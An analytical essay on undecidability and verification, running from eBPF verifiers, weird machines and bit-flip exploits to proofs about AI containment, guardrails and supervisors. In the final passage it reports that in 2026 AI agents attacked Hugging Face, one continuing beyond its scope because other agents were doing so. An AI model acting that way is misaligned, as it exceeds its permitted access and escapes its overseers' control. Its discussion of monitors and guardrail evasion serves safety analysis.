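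An FPGA is hard to examine, though, because its logic is microscopic and its manufacturer keeps the design secret. *A computer with provable immunity against hacking* describes Dauug|36, a computer designed without FPGAs or ready-made processors for this reason. Owners would solder it together from simple logic gates and memory chips, and could check the connections by eye and with a meter. It would cost $1,000 to $2,000 and execute about 16 million instructions per second. The page describes a working simulation but no physical prototype.

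This design may prevent hidden backdoors in the hardware, but it doesn't justify the title's claim. Although Dauug|36 is made of simple parts, it is still a general-purpose computer that runs whatever programs its owner loads, so the undecidability results apply to its software as they do to any other.

### Programs that Linux will accept

*Ruling over unruly programs* (Garfinkel, 2003) suggested restricting software to make computers "less general-purpose". One example was JavaScript, which had no commands for writing or erasing files on the user's disk. Such a restriction limits what a program can access without limiting what it can compute. Garfinkel noted that JavaScript could still rewrite a web page and have the browser treat the result as a new program, which caused trouble for many websites that let visitors post their own HTML.

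Linux's eBPF restricts what a program can access and what it can compute. Its verifier follows the paths through a program and records what each value could be. For example, if the program reads a byte from a network packet and keeps only the lowest four bits, the verifier records that the result is between 0 and 15. It then lets the program use that result to select an entry from a 16-entry table.

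The verifier has to consider both sides of each branch, so twenty branches in a row can produce more than a million paths, a small case of state explosion. To save work, the verifier abandons a path when it reaches a point it has already checked under conditions at least as general.

At first, eBPF accepted only programs with at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. Such a program must halt, because it can only move forward. Developers then wanted to use eBPF for larger tasks, such as distributing network traffic among servers and watching for intruders, and the kernel's maintainers relaxed the rules. In 2019 they let the verifier examine up to a million instructions for privileged users and allowed loops if the verifier could follow them to the end. A loop that repeats ten instructions a thousand times may use up 10,000 of the million.

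In 2022 the maintainers added a function that runs a loop on a program's behalf, up to about 8 million times, without the verifier following every repetition. Accepted programs still have to halt, but that guarantee is now weaker in practice because a program can put one of these loops inside another, allowing about 70 trillion repetitions. At a billion repetitions a second, that would take more than 19 hours.

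The verifier has also become more complicated, and a mistake in it can expose the whole kernel. At a hacking competition in 2020, a contestant exploited an error in how the verifier calculated the possible range of 32-bit values. The verifier accepted a program that could read and write kernel memory outside its permitted area, and the contestant used that program to gain full control of the computer. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, so on those systems the verifier mainly protects the kernel from mistakes by users who already have extensive powers over it.

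### Wynne's "frozen" circuits

Michael Wynne, a former US Air Force Secretary, called for "frozen" analogue circuits, which nobody can reprogram, to replace the programmable internet appliances that serve critical systems such as water pumps, gas lines and the electrical grid (Wynne, 2016, in *Cyber Security and Defense*). Wynne also proposed protecting federal websites this way in an op-ed for the news site Breaking Defense.

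Wynne claims in the op-ed that academics have known since 1934 that "Turing computers" are inherently vulnerable to hacking, because "Godel and Keene" proved it. But Turing didn't describe his machines until 1936, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, concern formal systems. "Keene" is presumably Stephen Kleene, who helped take notes on lectures Gödel gave at Princeton in 1934, which may explain the date.

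Neither Gödel nor Turing was writing about hacking. The undecidability results about access rights and viruses came decades later, in 1976 and 1984, and even they don't imply that every computer is vulnerable.

Wynne's proposal rests on a rule that engineers should understand a system's output for every input before they switch it on, which is close to the nuclear regulator's test. But a circuit that cannot be changed can still be complex. Minsky's universal machine has a fixed table, and Johnson took control of it just by supplying data. A circuit that did everything a modern router does would also have far too many states for anyone to test every input.

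Making the circuits analogue adds little. Wynne recalled building circuits in a school "analog laboratory", but they were made from AND and NAND gates, which are basic parts of digital computers. They were easy to understand because they were small.

Freezing a circuit also makes its mistakes permanent. Wynne described an autopilot for the AC-130 gunship that moved the flaps and rudder erratically in tests because its program was reading from a random number generator instead of a control table. Programmers can correct an error like that by changing one reference, but if it had reached a frozen circuit, engineers would have had to replace the hardware in every aircraft. An FPGA avoids this problem because it can be reconfigured, but its owners then have to prevent attackers from reconfiguring it.

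### The costs of restriction

People who give up flexibility often want some of it back, as eBPF's developers did. *The Binary Verdict Engine* (van der Kruk, 2025) addresses this need for flexibility in FPGA filters. Some organisations often change the formats they allow, but producing a new FPGA configuration takes specialist knowledge. Van der Kruk also considers reconfiguration a security risk, because it can make the chip do anything.

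Van der Kruk's solution was an FPGA that engineers configure once. It then runs a small program for each format, written with nine instructions that include jumps and calls. Switching formats is easy, but the design is slower than a circuit built for a single format. It is also closer to the processor that Macadam wanted to exclude. If only the operator can load these programs, an attacker's data can't become a program, but someone still has to make sure that each program is correct.

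A restricted device can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. The circuit that Cliche and colleagues built checks that a message is well-formed JSON, but a well-formed message can still set a pump to a dangerous speed. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus describes messages whose fields contradict one another, such as an object whose declared length exceeds that of the object meant to contain it. A program that reserves memory for the outer object and then copies in the inner one may overwrite other data. A filter can prevent this only if its designer thought to include a rule about the two lengths.

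Restricting one component doesn't remove the complexity of the task. When a word-processor document is imported by the transform-and-verify method, one program has to read the original format, including its fonts, tables and images, and another has to build a new document on the protected side. The circuit between them checks only the simple format they use to communicate. If that format carries only plain text, it is easy to check and the second program has little to interpret, but users lose the tables and images. Each feature users keep makes the format harder to check and gives attackers more code to target on the protected side.

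Restriction therefore has the fewest drawbacks when the task is small and rarely changes, such as shutting down a reactor or sending out sensor readings. In an office whose staff exchange all kinds of documents, most of the code that attackers can reach is still ordinary software. There, the circuit mainly helps by keeping an attacker who takes over the first program from automatically controlling the second.

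## Unintended computation in restricted designs

Most designers who want a finite-state machine write a program that imitates one on a general-purpose processor instead of building a circuit, because such processors are cheap. Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity* summarises a 2018 talk in which the security researcher Thomas Dullien pointed out that, for most of history, complex devices cost more than simple ones. Now some general-purpose processors cost pennies, and a custom device that did less would be far more expensive.

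A processor that implements a restricted state machine has many more states than the state machine does. If a fault puts the processor in a state that the design doesn't contain, a proof about the design no longer describes what the processor does.

Suppose a programmer implements the vestibule controller on an ordinary processor and stores its state in one byte, as 0 for "both shut", 1 for "outer open" and 2 for "inner open". The design does not use the other 253 values. To find the next state, the program multiplies the stored number by three, adds the input's number, and reads that entry of the table.

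If a fault flips one bit and turns the 2 into 130, the program reads about 390 places into a table with nine entries and uses whatever is there as the next state. If that part of memory holds text that visitors type into an entry phone, a visitor can choose the controller's next state, even though the published table is still correct.

### Weird states and weird machines

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a formal account of such failures. It treats a program as an attempt to imitate the intended finite-state machine, the one the programmer meant to build. Identifying a flaw requires this machine because it defines correct behavior. The account covers all software on real computers, since their memory is finite, but most intended machines are enormous and nobody has written them down.

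The computer's possible states fall into three groups:

- **Sane states** represent a state of the intended machine, as the values 0, 1 and 2 do in the controller.
- **Transitory states** occur while the program is working out an intended move. From a transitory state, the program always reaches the intended next state, whatever input arrives, and outputs nothing on the way.
- **Weird states** are all the others, such as the value 130.

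A program in a weird state usually keeps running, applying instructions written for sane states to a state they don't fit. Dullien calls the resulting computer a weird machine. Its inputs act as instructions because each one makes the code change the memory. An attacker who has worked out these effects can combine them into a program. Nobody designed this instruction set, so its power is hard to judge in advance. Dullien lists several flaws that many experts thought harmless until someone exploited them.

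Dullien defines exploitation as bringing the computer into a suitable sane state, moving it into a weird state, and then sending inputs that make it violate a security policy. If no input leads to a violation, the weird state is still an error, but attackers can't exploit it.

Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states. A refinement proof can rule out these mistakes, but it normally assumes that the hardware works, and hardware faults can also cause weird states. In 2015 Dullien and Mark Seaborn gained control of an operating system's kernel by exploiting memory chips in which bits sometimes flip. Weird machines can also arise when a proof doesn't cover everything a program can do. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) describes this problem in systems that run a stranger's program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

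### Two versions of one small server

Dullien's main example is a tiny server that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000. If the server already holds that password, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair.

The policy is that a user can obtain another user's secret only by guessing the password. Dullien states this as a game in which a defender stores a random secret under a random password. An attacker sends the server n inputs, some before the defender's and some after. The server is secure if the attacker's chance of obtaining the secret is at most n/2^32.

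Dullien then gives the attacker an unrealistically strong power. The attacker may pause the server once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of its memory, except in a few cells that stand for the processor's registers. The attacker cannot change the program's instructions.

One version of the server keeps the pairs in an array, a fixed row of 10,000 cells that it searches from the beginning. The other uses linked lists to save time. Each list entry has a third cell that holds the address of the next entry, so the server can search only the entries in use.

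An attacker can exploit the linked-list version by flipping one bit of an address. This can make the server start reading an entry one cell too late, so that it reads a secret as a password and an address as a secret. When the server deletes the misread entry, it writes an address into what it treats as the entry's third cell, overwriting the defender's password. The attacker can work out that address and therefore knows the new password.

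The array contains no addresses, so a flipped bit can only change a stored password or secret. If the attacker stored the affected password-secret pair, they could have made the same change with ordinary inputs, by retrieving the pair and storing a different one. If the defender stored it, the attacker didn't know the old password and doesn't know the new one. A flip can still create a weird state, for example by giving two entries the same password, but Dullien shows that the attacker gets nothing from it that they couldn't have obtained with ordinary inputs.

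The proof converts any attacker who flips a bit into one who doesn't but who sends at most 10,000 extra inputs, mostly to fill and empty cells so that a pair ends up in the right place. Dullien concludes that the flip doesn't give the attacker an advantage of even one bit. For short attacks, the argument supports only a slightly weaker conclusion, that the flip helps no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, which raise the chance of success by at most about 1 in 430,000.

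The result also depends on the defender never retrieving the secret in the game, so the proof doesn't have to cover what happens after a retrieval. When someone retrieves a secret, the array version overwrites the password with zero but leaves the secret in memory, and one flipped bit could then give that secret a new, known password.

Even so, the comparison is useful to designers. Both versions implement the same intended machine, so no analysis of that machine could have told them apart. The linked list is a basic data structure, which suggests that attackers can exploit a fault even in a fairly simple program.

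The attack also added no new code and kept to the program's intended order of instructions, so executable space protection would not have stopped it. Dullien recommends defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, whatever the attacker meant to do next. The vestibule controller's program could check at each use that the stored number is 0, 1 or 2.

### Unintended moves between valid states

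That check would miss some faults. If a bit flips while the outer door is open, the stored 1 can become 0, which means "both shut". The controller will then open the inner door on request while the outer door is still open. Both values are valid, so the controller's memory never held a weird state.

In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Dullien's definition of exploitation requires a weird state, so it excludes unintended moves between sane states. Dullien's proof about the array does consider those moves.

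Paykin and colleagues proposed defining an exploit by the behaviour it causes. They compare a program's source code with the compiled version that the computer runs. An attack counts as an exploit if it makes the compiled program behave in a way that the source program could not, whatever other code the source program was combined with.

A simple example is a program that outputs a number x, written in a language that has no negative numbers. The compiled version stores x as an ordinary integer, so an attacker who controls x can make it output −1. The weird machine in this example can only output negative numbers.

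Adding a check that outputs 0 when x is negative solves the problem, because the original program could also have output 0. A check that outputs nothing doesn't completely solve it, because the original program always outputs something.

The definition also covers harmless behaviour. If the original language assumes unlimited memory, for instance, a compiled program that runs out of memory counts as exploited. Someone still has to judge whether the unintended behaviour violates a policy that matters.

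### The unused rules in Minsky's machine

Johnson's attack on Minsky's universal machine needed only unexpected letters in the input, not a hardware fault. It worked because the machine's table had rules for situations that Minsky never intended. Minsky's diagram shows 45 rules. To keep it readable, he left out the most common kind, in which the machine leaves the symbol unchanged, stays in the same state and moves on. Readers are supposed to add one of these for every combination of state and symbol that the diagram doesn't show. That adds about 140 rules, of which the machine needs about half. Johnson's attack uses nearly 30 of the unneeded ones.

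Johnson suggests checking the input, listing only the rules that the machine needs, and writing the user's data in special symbols that only certain rules can read or write. Just 17 of the machine's 184 rules are supposed to work on that data.

Unused combinations also occur in circuits, even those without a processor. A circuit for the 12-state date filter needs four bits to store its state. Four bits have 16 possible patterns, so four are unused. If the designer doesn't specify what the circuit does in those patterns, the tools that generate it may determine its behavior.

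The circuit's designer can analyse all of its weird states. The full table, including the unused patterns, has 16 × 256 = 4,096 entries, and a search can start from every pattern, not just the intended starting state. By contrast, the toy computer in Dullien's example has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, or about 2.1 million bits, so nobody could list its weird states.

### Computing power and privilege

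An attacker who can make a device compute anything can't necessarily do harm with it. Harm depends on privilege, which is what the device can read, change or control. Suppose the vestibule has a mechanical interlock that physically prevents one door from opening while the other is open. An attacker could turn the controller into a universal computer and still be unable to open both doors at once. Without the interlock, the single bit flip from 1 to 0 is enough to open both, even though it gives the attacker no new computing power.

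Minsky's machine is an extreme case of computing power without privilege. It was already universal, so Johnson's attack didn't expand what it could compute. The attack let the user choose the program, which is a serious failure on a computer that holds other people's data, but Minsky's machine has no files, secrets or network. NVD's *CVE-2021-32471*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, quotes Johnson as saying the flaw "has no real-world implications", but INCIBE's *CVE-2021-32471* (2021), the corresponding entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 7.8, or "high".

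Attackers have exploited unintended computation on iPhones through JBIG2, an image format that has no scripting language. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, attributed the attack to the spyware company NSO Group. JBIG2 commands can perform logical operations on bits, and a flaw in Apple's decoder let them work on memory outside the image. According to Google researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, the attackers used more than 70,000 of these commands to build a small computer, with registers and a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers.

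That computer was still confined to a sandbox, which limited what the decoder could reach. As Beer and Groß (2022) explain, the attackers needed a separate stage to escape, and that stage relied only on logic errors in the software. They used the extra computing power to search memory and prepare the next stage, but it didn't give them access to the rest of the phone.

*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) argues that Turing completeness is unavoidable in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, because any implementation has memory, arithmetic, conditional branches and loops, which together are enough to perform any computation.

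Collins and colleagues do not fully show that TLS is Turing complete. The vestibule controller also has a memory, makes choices and repeats its cycle forever, yet it is a finite-state machine with three states. Turing completeness requires memory that can grow without limit and a way to operate that memory as a tape through inputs. The memory they point to is a small, fixed record that a program attaches to each connection. They acknowledge that their proofs are sketches and that they haven't encoded a Turing machine in TLS.

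Collins and colleagues wrote a server that is supposed to send private data only over strongly encrypted connections. Older versions of TLS let the two sides renegotiate their encryption during a connection, but this server checks the encryption's strength only at the start. It therefore keeps sending private data after a client has switched to weaker encryption. They also wrote a monitoring program that repeats the check every time it reads data, and it detected the switch.

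The researchers classify both programs as Turing-complete and conclude that Turing completeness "alone says nothing about correctness". Their experiments are narrow because they wrote the vulnerable server themselves and used a version of the OpenSSL library that no longer receives security updates. The current version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, has no renegotiation of this kind.

The server's policy depends only on whether a connection's encryption is currently strong and whether the server has approved the connection. These two facts give four combinations, and the policy forbids only "weak but approved". A search of those four states would find the flaw immediately, so the flaw isn't an example of undecidability either.

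## The same limits applied to AI systems

An AI system is a program, so the theorems about programs apply to it too. Whether they rule out ever verifying that a sufficiently capable AI is safe depends on the assumptions made about the AI, the policy and the checker. Several researchers have concluded that such verification is impossible. For example, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) that Gödel's theorem and the halting problem imply that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a laptop can run almost any program, and its behaviour is still easy to predict when the program just prints 010101... forever.

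### Deciding whether an AI would harm people

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether people could contain a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Their containment procedure has two parts. The first, Harm(R, D), determines whether a program R would harm people if it ran on the input D, which represents the state of the world. The second runs R if it would not harm people and disables it if it would.

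The proof follows the earlier argument about the secret key, but the program calls a routine named HarmHumans instead of leaking the key. Alfonseca and colleagues define a program that runs any Turing machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans. If the procedure Harm could always decide whether such a program harms humans, it could also decide whether T halts on I, which is impossible in general.

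This rules out a procedure that works for every program, but an AI's owners need to check only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge raises this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to avoid it by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input. Under that assumption, the proof applies to a single AI, just as a single set of access rules can be undecidable if it encodes a universal machine. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People similarly can work through any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing what to work on.

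That reply is weaker for AI agents that write and run programs in their ordinary work. A better reply is that if harm always comes from calling one known routine, HarmHumans, nobody has to predict whether T halts. A monitor can let the program run and block the call, just as it can block a message containing the key. The containment procedure excludes this option only because it requires a verdict before the program starts. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that waits for the call, although *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the theorem as being about decisions at runtime.

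Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks are still possible, and that their error rate can be very small but never zero. However, a sound analysis never approves a harmful program, so all of its errors are false alarms.

They also compare the problem to finding "busy beavers", the Turing machines with a given number of states that write the most symbols before halting. At the time, nobody had managed to prove that about 40 of the five-state machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a machine-checked proof, but the general problem is undecidable.

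### Gödel's theorem and forbidden prompts

Companies that run chatbots use guardrails to block some prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues from Gödel's theorem that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency.

The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, published in 1974, which concerns the lengths of programs. Every text can be printed by some program, even if that program has to contain the whole text. There are finitely many programs of up to a million bits and infinitely many forbidden prompts, so some of the prompts can only be printed by longer programs.

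Suppose a proof system that proves only true statements could prove that a particular forbidden prompt can be printed only by a program of more than a million bits. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof for some prompt x, and print x. This program would be much shorter than a million bits, and raising the limit would hardly lengthen it, since the number one million takes only 20 bits to write. It would therefore print x, contradicting the proof. So for a large enough limit, the system can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

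The unprovable truth is about how long a program must be to print x, not whether a guardrail can recognise x as forbidden. The search even goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires a program that can recognise them.

Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the letters "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies to them, but a finite-state machine with five states recognises every one.

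Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real chatbots, which limit prompt length. This version has the same gap and another flaw. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because a false statement has no proof, but the theorem requires the statement to be true.

Vassilev may still be right about existing guardrails. The paper cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. Companies want to block prompts with a certain meaning, but people can express that meaning in endless ways, and nobody has defined exactly which prompts have it. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks and update the rules, which is sensible whether or not Gödel's theorem applies.

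### Fixed weights and limited prompts

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Most current models are transformers, which process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes each token in a finite number of steps, so that computation always halts. If a prompt can have up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5000 possible prompts. If answers also have a maximum length, a checker with unlimited time could try every prompt, so undecidability doesn't prevent verification of the model by itself.

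In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. They asked when it is decidable whether such a transformer accepts any text at all. The developer of a spam filter might ask a similar question to find out whether any message containing certain warning words can get through.

The question is undecidable if texts can be of any length and the arithmetic becomes more precise as they get longer, even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. It is decidable if texts have a maximum length, or if the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as it does on real chips.

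Decidable questions can still be too hard to answer in practice. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that any transformer with fixed precision is equivalent to a finite-state machine, even if it reads texts of unlimited length. But the equivalent machine can be enormous, because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits when N is 10.

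Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, checking whether a transformer accepts any input at all takes memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. They worked with a simplified transformer that attends to one position in the text at a time. Großmann points out that worst-case results like this don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop and can use tools. If the agent can store files and run programs, it can use the computer's memory and do anything that a program it writes can do. Verifying everything it might do is then as hard as verifying everything a general-purpose computer might do. Its owners can instead use the strategy of the xv6 proof, which is to limit what any program can reach, without having to analyse the program.

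### An AI that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a more ambitious argument, with five premises:

1. A true AGI can compute anything a Turing machine can, and can modify itself without restriction.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether every such system is safe. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough to describe them leaves some true statements about safety unproved.
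3. Considering only finite machines doesn't help, because of a theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot.
4. A certificate for one version of an AGI doesn't carry over to the next.
5. Any supervisor capable of checking an AGI must itself be an AGI.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only "narrow" AI, which has stopped changing what it computes, can have a certificate of lasting safety.

The second premise is about all systems, but Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable, so much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Suppose a rule turns each program into its next version and makes some safe programs unsafe. Whether the rule changes a given program from safe to unsafe or the reverse is a property of what the program computes, so Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

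That result is correct, but it doesn't imply that a system must stop changing before anyone can certify it. Suppose a policy requires a program to answer every question with a number other than 0, and a modification rule adds 2 to every even answer and replaces every odd answer with 0. The rule turns a program that always answers 1 into one that always answers 0, so it meets the theorem's conditions. But a program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, then 8, and keeps changing this way without ever breaking the policy.

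Designers could also let an AI install a new version of itself only if a separate, fixed checker accepts a proof that the version obeys the policy. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, called proof-carrying code, and objects that the AI would have to give up safe changes that it can't prove safe. Every sound analysis has this drawback, but the AI can still make the changes that it can prove safe.

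### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, published in 1950, is about sentences that use only "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" to describe objects and the relations between them. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with a table showing which are related. For example, the vestibule controller's three states form a finite structure if one state is related to another whenever some input leads from the first to the second. The controller's table shows that the sentence "every state leads to 'both shut'" is true in this structure.

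An algorithm can check whether any such sentence is true in a given finite structure. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is true in at least one finite structure. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is true in all finite structures either, because a sentence is true in all of them exactly when its negation is true in none.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of the machine halting, laid out as a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape. The sentence requires the first row to show the starting tape, each later row to follow from the one before by the machine's rules, and some row to show the machine halting. A finite grid satisfying the sentence exists if and only if the machine halts.

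Each structure is finite, but there is no limit on how large a structure can be. A single binary relation on three objects can take 512 forms, and on ten objects about 10^30. An algorithm could in principle check every structure up to a given size. The theorem implies that no algorithm can work out, for every sentence, a size at which the search can stop.

The theorem therefore limits general methods for proving that a policy holds on machines of every size, but it doesn't rule out checking one computer with a fixed amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that modifies itself might move to any finite configuration next. This is a good reason not to rely on a check of its present configuration, but a hypervisor can limit how much memory the AI ever gets. People can also prove particular guarantees for every size. For example, the loop invariant for the program that erases a password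 holds however much memory the password occupies.

### Must a supervisor be as general as the AI it supervises?

Gumbau Mezquita's fifth premise leads to a regress. According to the argument, a supervisor must be Turing-complete to check everything that a Turing-complete AI might do. The supervisor would then be an AGI itself and need its own supervisor, so the last supervisor in the chain would always be unverified, no matter how many people added.

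But a system can be Turing-complete without being generally intelligent. Minsky's universal machine, for example, needs fewer than 200 rules. A supervisor can likewise be a short, fixed program that people can analyse. The regress theorem excludes such supervisors by assuming that every supervisor modifies itself, under a rule that makes some safe programs unsafe, but designers don't have to build supervisors that way.

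Gumbau Mezquita argues that weaker supervisors miss some unsafe behavior. Suppose a supervisor tests version 5 of an AI on the inputs 0 to 5, version 6 on the inputs 0 to 6, and so on. If each version behaves properly on the inputs in its test but misbehaves on all larger ones, every version passes despite being unsafe.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. It doesn't apply to a supervisor that reads the program, because a proof about the program can cover infinitely many inputs. It also doesn't apply to a monitor that checks each action as it happens. If version 5 receives the input 6 and attempts a forbidden action, the monitor can block it without having tested that input.

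How capable the supervisor must be depends on the policy. Blocking every connection to a payroll database takes no intelligence, but detecting that a business plan subtly excludes certain customers may take a great deal. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), the source of the business-plan example, proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful requests. Where a policy requires this kind of judgement, the supervisor may have to be another large AI model, which people can't check by reading a table.

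### AI built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can verify every AI. They propose building AI from components already proved to have a desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, so a network with a finite number of layers also finishes.

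They also propose a "judge", a program that checks each input and output. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge approves. One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might output an impossible probability, such as 1.3, so a final step changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0. The result is then always between 0 and 1, although the estimate may still be wrong.

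Melo and colleagues require the AI to halt because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. Many policies don't need this requirement. For example, if outputs are the AI's only way to affect the world, an AI that runs forever without producing one can't leak a key. But an agent acts many times before it finishes. Checking only its final output would be too late to stop the earlier actions, so the judge has to check each one.

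To guarantee that an agent halts, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. The limit has to be low enough for people to analyse the system's behaviour, and they mention 2^80 steps as a tractable scale. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would take two weeks to reach it.

They also suggest giving the AI a goal that subtracts a penalty that grows over time and eventually exceeds any reward for continuing. Unlike the counter, which works whatever the AI's goals are, this works only if the AI pursues the goal it was given, which is often what people want to verify.

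Halting alone also does not make safety decidable, as the earlier example of a server that always answers shows. The inputs must also have a maximum length, as they do in Melo and colleagues' example of a neural network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that even a decidable system may be misaligned.

Another limitation of building from proven components is that many safety properties don't carry over to the combined system, although halting does when the components run one after another. Suppose two controllers each operate one door of the vestibule, and each opens its door only when someone presses that door's button. Both work correctly, but if people press both buttons, both doors open. Großmann similarly argues that individually aligned AI systems can form harmful groups.

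### "Harm" has no formal definition

Melo and colleagues write that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this by assuming that harm is a known routine. Neither paper defines harm in a way that a program could apply.

Großmann distinguishes three obstacles to specifying how an AI system should behave. People disagree about which values should count. Even when they agree, it may be hard to find out what they want or to predict an action's effects. Their values also change over time, partly because of the AI systems they use.

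In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. Nobody could have discovered this by analysing the AI or its output, because the pathogen might not have existed yet.

Specifying which states are forbidden is a more basic problem than undecidability. A machine that could solve the halting problem could determine whether any program will ever enter a forbidden state, but only after someone had specified those states.

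Großmann argues that general guarantees are unattainable for AI in open-ended settings, but accepts that people can specify narrow rules, such as a list of actions an agent may take. Such rules leave out much of what people mean by harm, but they can still cover serious failures. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued because other agents were doing it. A rule against connecting to outside computers would have forbidden the attack without defining harm, but would have prevented it only if the agents could not bypass the component enforcing the rule.
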